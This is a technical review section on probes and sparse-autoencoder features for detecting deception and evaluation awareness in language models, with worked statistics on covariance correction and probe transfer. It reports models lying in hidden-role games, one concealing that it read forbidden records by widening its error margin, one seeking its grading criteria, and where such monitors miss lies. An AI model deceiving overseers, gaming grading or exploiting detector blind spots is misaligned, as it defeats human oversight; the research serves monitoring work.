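Tests for whether a model represents that someone is evaluating it have the same two-class design. Researchers usually subtract the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that announce a test. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out that this method also has no rule for choosing among the many prompts that could announce a test. It also found that a direction built to carry no information about testing still recovered much of each published score. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) likewise found that such probes may respond to the layout of test questions, although it used only linear probes on one model and doesn't rule out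 a distributed representation.

Nobody seems to have published tuning curves for deception. We can't tell from the available comparisons of honest and dishonest answers whether a half-truth activates the same units as an outright lie but more weakly, or different units.

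## Is deception one feature, one direction or many?

A single feature can work as a lie detector only if it is active when the model itself deceives someone, not just when it processes text about deception. The feature's label can't guarantee this, because whoever writes the label has seen only the texts that activate the feature most strongly, and texts that mention fraud or betrayal usually describe deception by someone other than the model.

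### Labelled features during a lie

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested labelled features with a game of hidden roles. The model reads an invented record of a game between two factions, in which it is the secret leader of the Fascists. The other players then demand to know which side it is on. Telling the truth would probably lose the model the game, and breaking the rule against lying carries no real penalty. All 38 models tested lied at least once. In a version with snails and slugs instead of political parties, all six models tested also lied.

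DeLeeuw and colleagues then looked at sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in a Gemma 2 model. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Of the features they expected to be active, only "secrecy in interactions" reliably was, but it could be active throughout a game about secret roles, whatever the player says.

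They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by adjusting more than 100 features labeled as related to deception. The model, playing the "Slugmaster", kept saying it was a Snail even with these features at their lowest setting. The same tool worked on simpler topics. For example, turning down a feature for bananas kept the model from mentioning them.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted its responses by whether it made the trade. This time they ignored the SAE features' labels and looked at all the features together. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, the trades and the refusals formed separate clusters.

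The two experiments test different things, so comparing them doesn't show that pooling works better. The 149 responses differ in whether the model traded, which isn't the same as whether it lied. The features that separated them best had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "securities market regulation", so the map may mostly show which responses contain a trade. DeLeeuw and colleagues judged the separation by eye, from maps and heatmaps, and didn't report how well a readout would classify new responses.

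The evidence against the labelled features is also limited. Each model played between 2 and 30 times. Bluffing is normal in such games, so a model could represent its answer as a legitimate move, in which case a "betrayal" feature should be inactive.

### Features that helped auditors

Developers have had more success with single features. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on how it tested the model, Anthropic describes a conversation in which the model searched for AI news. An auditing program returned fake articles saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude didn't mention the articles and told the user that interpretability research was making progress.

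Two SAE features active around the start of this answer help to explain it. One represented ignoring a prompt injection, which is text planted in a model's input to manipulate the model. The other represented "holding back one's true thoughts". Anthropic concluded that the model had recognised the articles as fake but also represented its silence about them as concealment. Anthropic then checked a random sample of training transcripts for these features and found more cases, including one in which the model ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals without mentioning it.

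In the same system card, a feature for fraud or deception gave a clear false alarm. It was often active when a user asked the model to play a human character, even in a harmless exercise for call-centre staff. In another prompt, the instruction to "craft empathetic, professional emails" activated it before any mention of misleading people.

In April 2026, Anthropic used features to search Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts on a large scale. For each concept on a list that included deception and unsafe behavior, it found features that distinguished texts with the concept from similar texts without it. It then flagged any transcript in which one of these features was more active than in 99% of a reference set. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which Mythos Preview was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying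 groups that remained. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while Mythos Preview searched the computer for the criteria it would be graded on.

The review steps are necessary because each feature's threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. With 20 features that vary independently, 18% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold.

Anthropic also examined two cases in which earlier versions of the model had covered up wrongdoing. In one, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but it ran too broad a search and saw the answer to its task. It submitted that answer but widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did so. No worrying feature had been active when it wrote the search, which suggests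 that it saw the answer by accident. Comparing two moments in the same transcript gives better evidence than a single active feature, because the topic and the task stay nearly the same.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 similarly reports that when the model took reckless or destructive actions for a user, its activations indicated that it was aware of overstepping.

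These audits show that some features are active during real concealment, but not how often they miss it. Anthropic found some transcripts because a feature was active in them, so those transcripts can't include cases that the feature missed. And with millions of features to search (about 3 million for Opus 4.5), an investigator who already knows that a model cheated has a good chance of finding one with a fitting label.

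How Anthropic chose features may also explain part of the contrast with the Secret Agenda study. It selected many by how well they separated examples, whereas DeLeeuw and colleagues searched for features by label. The Llama autoencoders they used for the insider trading prompts also had only about 65,000 features.

Steering results are hard to interpret in either study. When Anthropic amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code", an earlier Mythos model searched less for passwords and other credentials it wasn't supposed to have, because it refused the task more often. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but in that case the model used ordinary methods. A feature's label could therefore be right even if suppressing the feature doesn't make a model honest. However, Anthropic's steering did change the model's behavior, while steering in the Secret Agenda study did not stop the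 lies.

### How many features carry the signal?

The blog post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* counts the features that differ between honest and deceptive answers in a model organism that Anthropic trained to hide an objective. Forty-three features differed after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold for significance by the number of features tested. The difference appeared only in the model's own replies, not in averages over whole conversations. The author compared the model with its original version and found that some of these features came from the deceptive training and others reflected older patterns in the model's language.

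A count like this depends on the amount of data, so the same model would seem to have more deception features in a larger study. Suppose we test 65,000 features whose scores follow bell curves. With about 200 examples of each class, a feature needs a d-prime of roughly 0.5 to have an even chance of passing the corrected threshold. With about 1,200 examples of each, a d-prime of 0.2 is enough.

We also can't infer from the count how much pooling would help. If 43 features each had a d-prime of 0.5, any one alone would have an AUROC of 0.64. Pooling them would raise the AUROC to 0.99 if their noise were independent, but only to 0.74 if every pair had a noise correlation of 0.3. The second case is plausible if an autoencoder spreads one quantity across many redundant features.

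Measuring accuracy as the number of features grows would be more informative. A researcher would rank the features on one set of examples, fit readouts to the best 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and plot their d-prime² on new examples. If the curve flattened after one or two features, a single-feature detector would lose little accuracy. The new examples should include other kinds of lies, because in the mouse recordings by Kafashan and colleagues, a small set of neurons that was nearly sufficient for one distinction did much worse on a closely related one.

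### Removing one direction after another

A linear probe already combines every number in an activation, so a model could have several probe directions that all detect deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tried to count these directions. They used six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, including two versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The models wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and the researchers trained probes on the activation at the last token to distinguish the two kinds of argument.

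The probes' accuracy was close to chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, about 80% for the larger ordinary models, and more than 90% for the larger DeepSeek model. Accuracy was highest about two thirds of the way through each model's layers. These models were following an instruction to argue for a wrong answer, which may differ from lying without being told to.

Next came the removal procedure, called iterative nullspace projection. If a trained probe has weights w, every activation x becomes

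x′ = x − w(wᵀx)/(wᵀw)

Boxo and colleagues deleted the probe's direction, which removes everything the probe reads and leaves the perpendicular directions untouched. They then trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. They counted 20 directions in the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and nearly 100 in both the Qwen model with 14 billion and the larger DeepSeek model.

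The procedure can take several rounds even when there is only one signal, so the number of rounds doesn't show that larger models have dozens of separate codes for deception. Suppose that a lie raises the first of two units by 1 and doesn't affect the second, so the difference between the class averages is δ = (1, 0). Each unit has a variance of 1, and their noise correlation is 0.5.

As in the earlier example with slopes of (1, 0), the best weights are (2, −1), which give a d-prime of 1.15. If we delete this direction, only the perpendicular direction (1, 2) remains. Along it, the class averages are 1/√5 = 0.45 apart and the variance is (1 + 4 + 2)/5 = 1.4, so the new d-prime is 0.45/√1.4 = 0.38. A second probe can still detect lies, even though only one unit responds to them.

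The count can also be too low. The table compares this example with two others in which every unit responds to the lie. The comparison assumes that each probe is the best possible linear readout.

| Example | d-prime at first | After one removal | After two removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One responsive unit that shares noise with another | 1.15 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Three responsive units with independent noise of variance 1, 4 and 16 | 1.15 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
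| Ten equally responsive units with independent noise of equal variance | 1.60 | 0 | 0 |

In the last example, ten units carry separate evidence, but the procedure counts a single direction.

The number of rounds depends mainly on the angle between the probe and δ. Each removal deletes a share of δ's squared length equal to the squared cosine of that angle, which is only 3% at 80°. When the noise is equal in all directions, the best probe points exactly along δ, so one removal is enough. Unequal or correlated noise turns the best probe away from δ, and fitting a probe to too few examples can also misalign it. Larger models have activation vectors with more dimensions, so the probe has more directions other than δ to point in, and their probes were also more accurate before any removal.

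If we instead delete the difference-of-means direction δ, the class averages become identical and no linear readout can do better than chance. One removal would therefore have been enough in every model, apart from errors in estimating δ. For monitoring, the result still means that deleting one probe's direction doesn't remove all the information about deception from a model's activations.

An experiment that compares only two classes yields only one δ, so researchers have to compare different kinds of lies to find out whether lies have one direction or several.

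### Probes that fail on other kinds of lies

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes mainly on DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They tested the probes on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies that models told in various situations. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral Small 3.1 at 20% and 66% of the way through the model.

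| What the model lies about | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained within the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76, 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40, 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Whether it knows a hazardous fact | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.93 |

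Besides their training data, the two columns differ in which activations the probes read. The high-scoring probes read activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. But this doesn't seem to explain the gap in scores, because a probe that read activations from the same question but was trained on other lies averaged only 0.41.

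More flexible probes didn't solve the problem either. One that could multiply pairs of numbers in the activation averaged 0.42. Another, restricted to one direction for truth and one for whether a statement is negated, averaged 0.48.

The best training data depended on the test set and the depth. At the shallower depth, for instance, training on omissions worked best for denials of hazardous knowledge, while training on exaggerations worked best for lies about the model itself. The full mixture of lies was never best. Moustafa and colleagues didn't test these differences for statistical significance.

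They also compared dense activations with 131,072 SAE features in Gemma 2 27B, using the same layer and training data. Logistic probes trained on other lies averaged 0.50 on the dense activations and 0.48 on the features. Probes trained within each test set averaged 0.77 on both. Rewriting the activations as SAE features therefore made little difference to a pooled readout. The comparison does not test how well a single feature would do, because each probe could use all 131,072.

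The strangest result is the probe's AUROC of about 0.14 on denials of hazardous knowledge. This is far below chance and means the probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents these lies in the opposite way to ordinary fabrications.

A simpler possibility is that the probe partly detects wording. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined the same kind of lie in Llama 3.3 70B. Of 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of 2,000 honest answers. Checking whether the reply denied knowledge distinguished lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916, without using the activations.

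A hypothetical example with two units shows how wording can reverse a probe's scores. Both units average zero for honest answers and have independent noise with a variance of 1. Unit 1 represents a knowing falsehood and rises by 1 in every lie. Unit 2 represents confident wording and rises by 1 in fabrications but falls by 2 in denials of knowledge.

| Weights | How we get them | AUROC on fabrications | AUROC on denials |
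|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Best for fabrications | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| (1, −2) | Best for denials | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| (1, −0.24) | Best for an equal mixture | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| (1, 0) | Unit 1 alone | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Each of the first two probes fails on the other's lies, even though both kinds of lie share a signal for falsehood. Poor transfer therefore doesn't prove that a model has no common representation of lying, and high scores within a test set don't prove that a probe has found such a representation. In this example, a single well-chosen unit would be the most consistent detector, but a researcher who had only fabrications would prefer the pooled readout because it scores higher on them.

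The reversal also depends on the layer. When Al Zami and colleagues trained a standard probe on Llama, its AUROC on denials of hazardous knowledge was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Moustafa and colleagues, however, found the reversal in Mistral at both depths they tried.

### Sixteen types of deception

If different lies need different readouts, one solution is to train a probe for each type. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* for 16 types of deception in Gemma 2 9B, including white lies, bluffs, concealment, forgery and lying under pressure.

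Natarajan and colleagues paired the same factual statement with two instructions, such as one telling the model to pretend to be honest and one telling it to pretend to be deceptive. They then trained a probe to classify which instruction the model had received. They withheld the last five tokens of the statement from the probe because the model's activations there would reveal whether the claim is true. To target a type of deception, they changed the wording of the two instructions.

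They tested the probes on ten sets of more realistic lies. A general probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The single probe that did best on validation examples averaged 0.721, and choosing the best of the 16 types separately for each test set raised the average to 0.797. The benefit varied widely, with the AUROC rising from 0.374 to 0.697 on one set of lies told under pressure but only from 0.984 to 0.985 on an explicit game of persuasion.

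The figure of 0.797 is optimistic because the researchers chose the best probes using the test results. To see how much of the gain was luck, they split each test set in half. The probe that did best on one half also did best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also tested the probes on generated examples of 16 types of deception. The matching probe was among the best three for 8 types and beat the general probe for 12. This suggests that the type of deception affects which probe works best, but that the types overlap a great deal.

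The overlap also appears in the scores. Natarajan and colleagues grouped the 16 probes by how strongly their scores correlated across the test examples and found four groups. The most strongly correlated group, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97, contained evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies. Another contained bluffs, concealment, impersonation, overt lies, partial truths and lying under pressure. A third contained backstabbing, hoaxes and pretense, and the fourth contained only counterfeiting.

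Calling these four codes for deception would be too strong. Two probes can give correlated scores because both respond to the length or tone of an answer. To count shared signals, we would want to know whether each type of lie shifts the activations in the same direction, and how large that shift is relative to the variation among honest answers.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token selections. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a lie. But the instructions also differ in other ways, such as the role they describe. The general probe flagged innocent fiction as deceptive, which suggests that it partly detects role-play. It also flagged a truthful answer about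 an aircraft's faults that the model gave while acting as a Boeing spokesperson. The probe for overt lies classified that answer correctly.

Probes trained directly on nine of the ten test sets had AUROCs of at least 0.993. As with Liars' Bench, the activations contain enough information to separate the examples in each set, but weights that work across all of them are hard to find in advance.

### Knowing the answer and denying it

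Al Zami and colleagues looked for directions that would transfer better, and used no labelled lies in the search. They had a model play various roles, averaged its activations for each role, and subtracted the average over 13 honest roles from the average over 12 deceptive ones. The deceptive roles included characters who pretend not to know things.

In Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary probes trained on one set of lies had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that set and 0.732 on the others. The persona direction averaged 0.916 on the same transfer test. It also transferred better than ordinary probes in Mistral and Gemma, but not in Qwen, where it averaged 0.453, which is below chance. This was partly because Qwen often failed to stay in role, but changing the instructions so that it stayed in role much more often only raised the score to 0.469.

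Two comparisons weaken the case that the Llama result reflects one general direction for deception. When the researchers left out denials of hazardous knowledge, a probe trained on all the other sets of lies together did about as well as the persona direction (0.915 against 0.917). A direction built from flattering and non-flattering roles did better than either (0.936), although none of its roles was deceptive. Directions built from random groups of roles did worse than the persona direction, so not every contrast between characters works. The feature that transfers across sets of lies could still be something broader than lying, such as a manner of speaking.

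To remove wording as a clue, Al Zami and colleagues selected lies and honest answers that all read "I do not know the answer." In Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. They differ only in whether the model knew the answer, so nobody could tell them apart from the reply alone.

They built a second direction for this purpose from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details that no one had recorded. After each question, they inserted the same denial into the model's reply. The knowledge direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of questions. Because the denial was always the same, the wording of the reply can't contribute to this difference.

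The next table compares the two approaches on replies with matching words. Its last column gives the AUROC that only 2.5% of random directions exceed.

| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Level that 2.5% of random directions exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
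| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

A random direction can reach an AUROC of 0.72 here, a score that would normally suggest modest success. This is probably partly because the lies and the honest replies answer different questions, so their activations also differ by topic. The knowledge direction has the same weakness. A program that read only the text could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, and 86% of the time on a second set with closer matches. However, a direction built from the second set gave nearly the same results. The Gemma comparison is weak evidence because it has only 34 lies and matches just the opening sentence of each reply.

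The knowledge direction helps explain what a detector must read to catch this kind of lie, in which the model knows the answer but denies knowing it. Neither part is deceptive alone, since a model can know an answer and give it, or truthfully deny knowing it. A detector therefore needs to read both, much as it needs to read both truth and assertion to identify a false report.

Al Zami and colleagues added the scores from the persona and knowledge directions. In Llama, this raised the AUROC on identical replies by 0.066 over the persona direction alone, but across all the sets of lies the improvement, from 0.916 to 0.922, was too small to distinguish from zero. In Gemma, adding the knowledge direction made transfer worse. Gemma's instructed lies tended to score lower on the knowledge direction than its honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.277.

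## Does correcting for correlated variability give better probes?

Correcting for correlated variability can make a probe much more accurate on prompts like those in its training set. In a study on predicting which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B would follow, the correction raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) from 0.81 to 0.97. But the correction needs thousands of examples, the corrected probe's weights are easy to misread, and its accuracy can be lower than an uncorrected probe's when the prompts change.

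### Three ways to choose the weights

Linear probes differ only in how they choose their weights w. The simplest choice is the difference-of-means direction δ. As with neurons, the covariance-corrected direction Σ⁻¹δ is the best linear readout if we know δ and the within-class covariance Σ exactly. Logistic regression computes neither direction. It turns the weighted sum of an activation x into a probability,

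p = 1/(1 + e^−(wᵀx + b))

and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

The difference-of-means and covariance-corrected directions are the same when δ lies along one of the principal axes of the noise, because Σ⁻¹ then changes only the length of δ. This is always the case when the noise has the same variance in every direction. Logistic regression gives the covariance-corrected direction if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and there is plenty of data, since the log-odds are then exactly δᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant. However, researchers usually penalize large weights, and with balanced classes a very strong penalty turns the weights towards the difference of means, so logistic regression often applies only part of the correction.

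Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use a hypothetical two-channel brain recording to show how much the correction can change the weights. The class averages differ by 3 in channel 1 and are equal in channel 2. The channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30.

| Readout | Weights (up to scale) | d-prime | Correct classifications |
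|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 2.97 | 93% |
| Covariance-corrected | (1, 2) | 4.63 | 99% |

Channel 2 doesn't respond to the class, but it gets twice the weight of channel 1 because it cancels much of channel 1's noise.

A probe can fail even when the class averages are far apart. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained several kinds of network on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could read the last digit of a number from the vector the network assigns to it. The averages for the ten digits were more spread out in an LSTM, an older design than the transformer, than in a transformer. But the LSTM's probe stayed at chance, while the transformer's scored 85 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). In the LSTM, the vectors for numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the classes overlapped. The best possible ratio of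 variance between classes to variance within them was about 100 times smaller than in the transformer. No correction could have made the LSTM's probe work, because even the best linear readout could barely separate the classes.

### Which instruction will the model follow?

*How Language Models Choose Sides* compares all three readouts. Developers can give a chat model instructions in a system message, which comes before the user's message. The researchers wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as "answer in JSON" (a data format) and "answer in plain prose", and split each pair between the system message and the user's message. Simple programs checked which instruction the answer followed. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, so the researchers balanced the two outcomes before training the probes. The probes used the activation at the last token of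 the prompt, before the model had written anything.

They repeated the comparison on two other models. The table gives the balanced accuracies, which for the probes are the best over all layers.

| Readout | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental conditions only | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Difference of means | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
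| Covariance-corrected | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The order is the same in all three models. However, the corrected probe scored best on the first token of the answer in gpt-oss and on the last token in Qwen, by which point anyone could see which instruction the model had followed.

The top row is the baseline, the classifier mentioned earlier that uses only the experimental conditions, not activations. The difference of means adds almost nothing over the baseline. Logistic regression adds 9 to 14 percentage points, and the covariance-corrected direction adds 16 to 20. In Llama, the corrected probe makes about 3 errors per 100 cases, compared with 20 for the baseline.

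Even these gains may be overstated, because the baseline adds up a separate contribution from each condition and can't account for interactions between them. Suppose a model always answers in JSON when either message asks for it. It follows the system message if the JSON instruction is there, and the user message if the instruction is there instead. Neither the pair of instructions nor their placement alone predicts which message the model follows, but together they predict it perfectly. A probe could pick up this interaction from the prompt without detecting how the model resolves the conflict. A stronger baseline would include such interactions.

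### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, a set of weights for reading a signal, from a pattern, the direction activity moves when the signal changes. In their two-channel example, the best filter is (1, 2) and the pattern is (1, 0). They warn that a surgeon who used filter weights to decide where to cut could remove tissue unrelated to the function in question and miss the tissue involved in it.

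To turn a filter into a pattern, we multiply it by the covariance of all the activity, with both classes pooled:

pattern ∝ Cov(x) · filter

In the example, if the classes are equally common, pooling them raises the variance of channel 1 from 1.02 to 3.27. The conversion then gives 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67 for channel 1 and −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0 for channel 2, which correctly shows that only channel 1 responds to the class. Brain researchers use this conversion before comparing regions, as in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

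In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) applied it to 150 language model probes, one for each of 25 tasks at three layers in two models. They had the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reason through questions step by step, then copied single activations from the reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. The probes predict which copied activations lead to the right answer.

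The patterns and the difference-of-means directions had a median cosine similarity of 0.99. This is largely expected, because multiplying Σ⁻¹δ by the covariance gives a multiple of δ. The probe weights, however, had a median cosine similarity to the patterns of only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen (angles of about 73° and 77°). So in these models, the best direction for reading the signal is far from the direction in which the activations move.

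To explain a pooled lie detector, we should find the SAE features that respond to deception by comparing each feature's average strength in honest and dishonest answers. Reading the labels of the features with the largest probe weights could mislead us. For example, a feature for legal language could have a large negative weight just because it cancels variation in topic.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that a sparse autoencoder contains both kinds of direction. The encoder weights that compute a feature's strength act as a filter, and the feature's dictionary entry acts as a pattern. The two can differ whenever dictionary entries aren't perpendicular. Fel and colleagues recommend using the encoder weights to detect a concept and the dictionary entry to change how the model uses it.

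### Steering along a filter

A researcher steers a model by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. The two-channel example shows why a filter can be a poor choice of vector. A real change of class adds 3 to channel 1 and leaves channel 2 alone. To raise the corrected readout's score by the same amount along its filter, (1, 2), we would add 0.6 to channel 1 and 1.2 to channel 2. Channel 1 would move only a fifth as far as it does in a real change of class, and channel 2 would move by about three standard deviations, to a value it would rarely take naturally.

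The instruction study found a similar gap between reading and steering. On a subset of four pairs of instructions, Llama followed the system message in 13.2% of coherent answers. Adding the covariance-corrected direction raised this to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition, although this direction separated the two outcomes best at that layer. The most effective vector was the average of four logistic regression directions, one for each pair of instructions, which raised compliance to 53.0%. At a lower strength, compliance was 39.5% with the average and between 11% and 26% with the individual directions.

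This comparison shows that a good readout can be a poor steering vector, but it doesn't show that a pattern would have worked better, because it left out the difference-of-means direction and the best-performing direction was an average of filters.

Fel and colleagues did compare filters with patterns, though in an image classifier. In their training pictures, water birds always appeared against water and land birds against land. They penalised the network for relying on a direction that represented the background, and then measured its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. They chose the direction v to maximise

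R²(v) × V(v)^γ

where R² is how well the position along v predicts the background, and V is how much the activations vary along v. Setting γ to 0 gives the covariance-corrected direction, and setting it to 1 gives the difference of means. As γ grows, v turns towards the direction in which the activations vary most. Accuracy was 61% to 63% with the covariance-corrected direction and at least 94% with the difference of means. It stayed about as high for γ between 1 and 2 and fell beyond that.

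Using averages doesn't guarantee successful steering either. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question from the average of the activations that led to the right answer and the average of those that didn't. Turning one activation to point along that direction raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they instead used the average of these directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. If lies differ as much as these questions do, an average deception direction might fail to steer the model on individual lies.

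### How many examples does the correction need?

An activation in Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 numbers, so its covariance has about 8.4 million distinct entries. At this size, the finite-sample correction that Kanitscheider and colleagues derived for neurons requires more than about 2,050 examples per class. The table shows what happens above that minimum, assuming Gaussian noise.

| Examples per class | Average d-prime² on the training examples if the classes don't differ | Share of d-prime² that remains on new examples |
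|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 162 | 2% |
| 2,500 | 18 | 18% |
| 5,000 | 2.8 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 0.17 | 96% |

The middle column shows the upward error that the finite-sample formula removes. The share in the last column compares a readout that uses the measured covariance with one that uses the true covariance and the same measured averages. It is roughly (2T − N − 3)/(2T − 2), where T is the number of examples per class and N is 4,096.

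With 2,500 examples per class, a corrected probe would classify about 98% of its own training examples correctly even if the labels were random. On new examples, it would keep only 18% of its d-prime², so the correction would have to raise the true d-prime² more than fivefold to outperform the plain difference of means.

These numbers are realistic for language model research. The instruction study fitted its logistic regression to 5,000 examples in total. When it shuffled the labels as a test, accuracy fell to just under 0.5. Accuracy on the training set would have stayed far above that, which suggests that the researchers scored the probes on new examples. Deception studies often have much less data. For example, Al Zami and colleagues had only 78 lies from Llama when they compared identically worded replies.

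The standard remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the measured covariance S with a much simpler one:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)S + αvI

Here v is the average variance, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Setting α = 0 gives the full correction, and setting α = 1 gives the difference of means. Researchers can try several values of α and keep the one that works best on examples held back from training.

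Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction and we have 2,500 examples per class. By chance, the measured variances range from about 0.01 to 3.6. The inverse then multiplies the direction that looks least noisy by about 400 times as much as the one that looks noisiest, although both are equally noisy. Shrinkage with α = 0.1 reduces this ratio to about 31.

Another way to save labelled examples is to estimate the covariance from unlabelled ones. Fel and colleagues note that the covariance of all activations differs from the within-class covariance only by a term along δ. This term doesn't change the direction of Σ⁻¹δ, so a developer could estimate the covariance from a large collection of ordinary answers and use the labelled lies only to estimate δ.

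Even with a perfectly known covariance, errors in estimating δ from 100 examples per class would reduce a readout's accuracy from an ideal 99% to about 85%. The unlabelled answers also have to vary in the same way as the lies. They may not, since deceptive answers varied more than honest ones in the Olmo model described earlier.

### Do the same weights come out twice?

Probe weights are less reproducible than differences of means. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each of their probes five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity was 0.82 for Llama's weights and 0.84 for Qwen's, but 0.99 for the patterns and the differences of means. Any two training sets shared three quarters of their questions, so weights from independent samples would probably agree less.

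In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) contrasted pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They split the topics into two halves to get separate samples, and computed a direction from each. Differences of means agreed better between the halves than logistic regression weights did in all 23 comparisons, and the gap was statistically clear in 17. But each half contained only about 30 pairs of messages, and even the differences of means could be unstable. At the last token, the cosine similarity between the two halves' differences of means was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, but only 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Probes still predicted the sentiment of Yoruba messages better than chance.

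A probe with unstable weights can still be a good detector. Suppose two units fluctuate independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98 because the second unit hardly varies.

This may partly explain why good probes in the instruction study pointed in such different directions. Across Llama's layers, the average cosine similarity was 0.30 between the corrected and logistic regression directions, and only 0.02 between the corrected and difference-of-means directions. Correlating two probes' scores on the same examples is a better way to test whether they detect the same thing than comparing their weights.

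A reproducible direction can also represent the wrong thing. In one of Said and colleagues' models, the sentiment directions from the two halves of the Yoruba data had a cosine similarity of 0.94. But the sentiment direction was almost identical to the difference between long and short sentences (cosine similarity 0.997).

### When the prompts change

The correction depends on the covariance of the training prompts. If new prompts vary in other ways, the weights that used to cancel noise can add it instead.

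Suppose a lie raises unit 1's activation by 1 and doesn't affect unit 2. Each unit has a variance of 1, and their noise correlation is 0.9 in the training prompts, so the best weights are (1, −0.9). The table compares how these weights, the difference of means and a half correction (1, −0.45) perform when the correlation changes.

| Noise correlation in the new prompts | AUROC, difference of means | AUROC, half correction | AUROC, full correction |
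|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The full correction works best if the correlation stays the same, but it does worse than no correction if the correlation disappears. A half correction is somewhat less accurate than the full one on familiar prompts but loses less accuracy on unfamiliar ones, which is another reason to use shrinkage.

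The correction can also protect a probe when the prompts change. Suppose the two units vary together because both respond to the length of an answer. If the honest answers in the new prompts are long enough to raise both units by 1, unit 1 has the same average for lies and honest answers. The AUROC of the difference of means then falls to 0.5, while the fully corrected readout still reaches 0.93 because it subtracts most of the effect of length.

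Whether the correction helps on new prompts depends on whether the source of the correlation is still present in them. A researcher can prepare for this by varying length, topic and tone within both classes of the training set. If every training answer has the same length, the probe can't learn to correct for length.

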